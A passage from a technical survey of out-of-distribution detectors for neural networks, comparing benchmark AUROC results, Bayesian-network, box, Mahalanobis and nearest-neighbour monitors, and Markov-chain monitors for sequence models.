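| House numbers | Traffic signs | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

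Plain confidence was best in three of the eight comparisons, including the one with digits and clothing. Testing the Liverpool monitor only on that pair, without comparing it with confidence, could therefore make it look better than it is. A stricter version of p-DkNN rejected 10% of ordinary MNIST digits, and the method needs more computation than most others here because it searches every layer.

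### Current benchmark scores

Recent comparisons often use OpenOOD, a public benchmark that includes datasets and implementations of many detectors. A common baseline is Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method that scales each list of activations to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested it on several networks trained on ImageNet-1k, using five collections of unfamiliar pictures. Its average AUROC was 91.3% on one network, where plain confidence reached 86.1%, and 72.0% on another.

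*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) estimates how far an input is from the boundary between two labels, and reports an average of 92.6% on ImageNet-200, a smaller set with 200 classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a collection of 3.1 million images and includes results for GRAM and ViM. GRAM stores the range of products of activations for each class and layer, so it resembles a box monitor that also checks pairs of neurons. ViM uses the part of the activations outside the main principal components. The Liverpool features discard this part, but ViM's score suggests that it can be informative.

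In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained MNIST classifiers on small datasets and tested them on clothing, typeface letters and two collections of handwritten characters. A nearest-neighbour monitor using the ten label scores of an ordinary network averaged 92.2% with 5,000 training images and 86.0% with 500. A confidence score based on the entropy of the label probabilities averaged 79.4% with 5,000 images. These results could serve as a target for the Bayesian network.

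| Ordinary pictures | Detector | Average AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, two networks | Mahalanobis++ | 91.3% and 72.0% | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| ImageNet-200 | Counterfactual distance | 92.6% | *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* |
| ICONIC-444 | GRAM | 95.5% | *ICONIC-444* |
| ICONIC-444 | ViM | 93.1% | *ICONIC-444* |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | Raina and Schmah |

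The rows use different networks and different unfamiliar pictures, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Several other papers claim the best results on their benchmarks. *COMBOOD* combines nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, while *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of an input's Mahalanobis distances to the different classes. Such improvements can be small. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) beat the second-best method by 0.88 points of AUROC on ImageNet-1k and 0.12 on CIFAR-10. Changing the network changed Mahalanobis++'s score by 19 points, so a developer would probably gain more from testing detectors on their own network than from looking for the latest detector.

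Neither the 16 rival detectors in *MahaVar* nor the nine scores that Raina and Schmah compare include the Bayesian network method, on/off patterns or class boxes. Interest in combining information from different stages has revived, however. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adds a "path-surprise" score to Mahalanobis++ and other distance methods to see whether the path of an input's representations provides evidence beyond the final representation.

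### Markov chains for sequence models

DeepStellar, a 2019 tool for testing recurrent neural networks, applies a similar idea to sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of activations, its hidden state, after each item. DeepStellar condenses these states with PCA, cuts each component into intervals, and treats every combination of intervals as one abstract state. It then counts how often each state follows another in the training data. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of a sequence of states is

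*P*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁)

The chain links successive time steps in a recurrent network, whereas the Bayesian network links successive chosen layers in an image classifier. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so one transition table can cover the whole sequence. An image classifier's layers have different weights, so each pair of neighbouring chosen layers needs its own tables.

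Treating each combination of intervals as a single state also avoids the independence assumption within a step, but it makes the table larger. Three features with five intervals each give 125 states and 15,625 possible transitions, compared with 1,875 entries in three Liverpool tables. However, each training sequence supplies many transitions, so a thousand 20-word sentences give 19,000.

Longer sequences have lower probabilities even if nothing about them is unusual. Ten transitions with probability 0.5 have a combined probability of about 0.001, and twenty have about 0.000001. A monitor should therefore average the log-probabilities over the transitions or look for single improbable ones. DeepStellar compares inputs by their abstract states and transitions, and reports success in detecting adversarial examples for image classification and speech recognition. That is a different test from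 detecting ordinary recordings in an unfamiliar language or with unusual background noise.

LUNA, a 2023 framework for large language models, builds similar state models from the hidden states a model produces as it processes or generates text. It also links the abstract states to scores for qualities such as truthfulness, so a state that mostly occurs with bad outputs can serve as a warning. This requires scored examples, while a monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs only ordinary data.

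Most large language models are transformers, in which the hidden state for one word can draw on all the preceding words through a mechanism called attention. A simple chain may therefore predict the next state poorly, because it uses only the previous one.

A layer-by-layer Bayesian network for a transformer would face a related problem, because a word's hidden state in one layer depends on the states of several words in the layer before. Adding features of all those words as parents would make the probability tables far too large, while averaging over the words first would hide an oddity in a single word. It is unclear whether anyone has built such a network.

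### Choosing a monitor

For an image classifier, a sensible starting point is plain confidence and a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour monitor on a late layer, because both are simple to build and widely tested. Class boxes are a good alternative if an operator needs to trace each alarm to a particular neuron and limit. The Bayesian network is more attractive for locating a distribution shift, because comparing its tables can show which layer changed. It could also supplement the other monitors if a test shows that it catches inputs they miss.

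| Monitor | Data needed | Run-time cost | Can an operator explain an alarm? | Published detection evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Many inputs per parent combination, no labels | Low | Partly, from the table entry | No detection rates for unfamiliar pictures |
| On/off patterns | Labelled images | Low, for up to about 200 neurons | Yes, from the neurons that differ | Wrongly labelled digits and traffic signs |
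| Class boxes | Many labelled images per class | Low | Yes, from the neuron and its limit | Unseen classes in four datasets |
| Input boxes | Inputs with few variables | Very low | Yes, from the variables and their ranges | Small demonstrations |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled images, more than there are neurons | Low for a late layer | With difficulty | Many benchmarks, up to 2026 |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored training activations | Grows with the training set | Yes, from the nearest images | Many benchmarks, up to 2026 |
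| p-DkNN | Labelled validation images | High | Partly, from the neighbours in each layer | Eight pairs of datasets |
| Markov chain | Many sequences | Low | Partly, from the transition | Mainly adversarial examples for DeepStellar |
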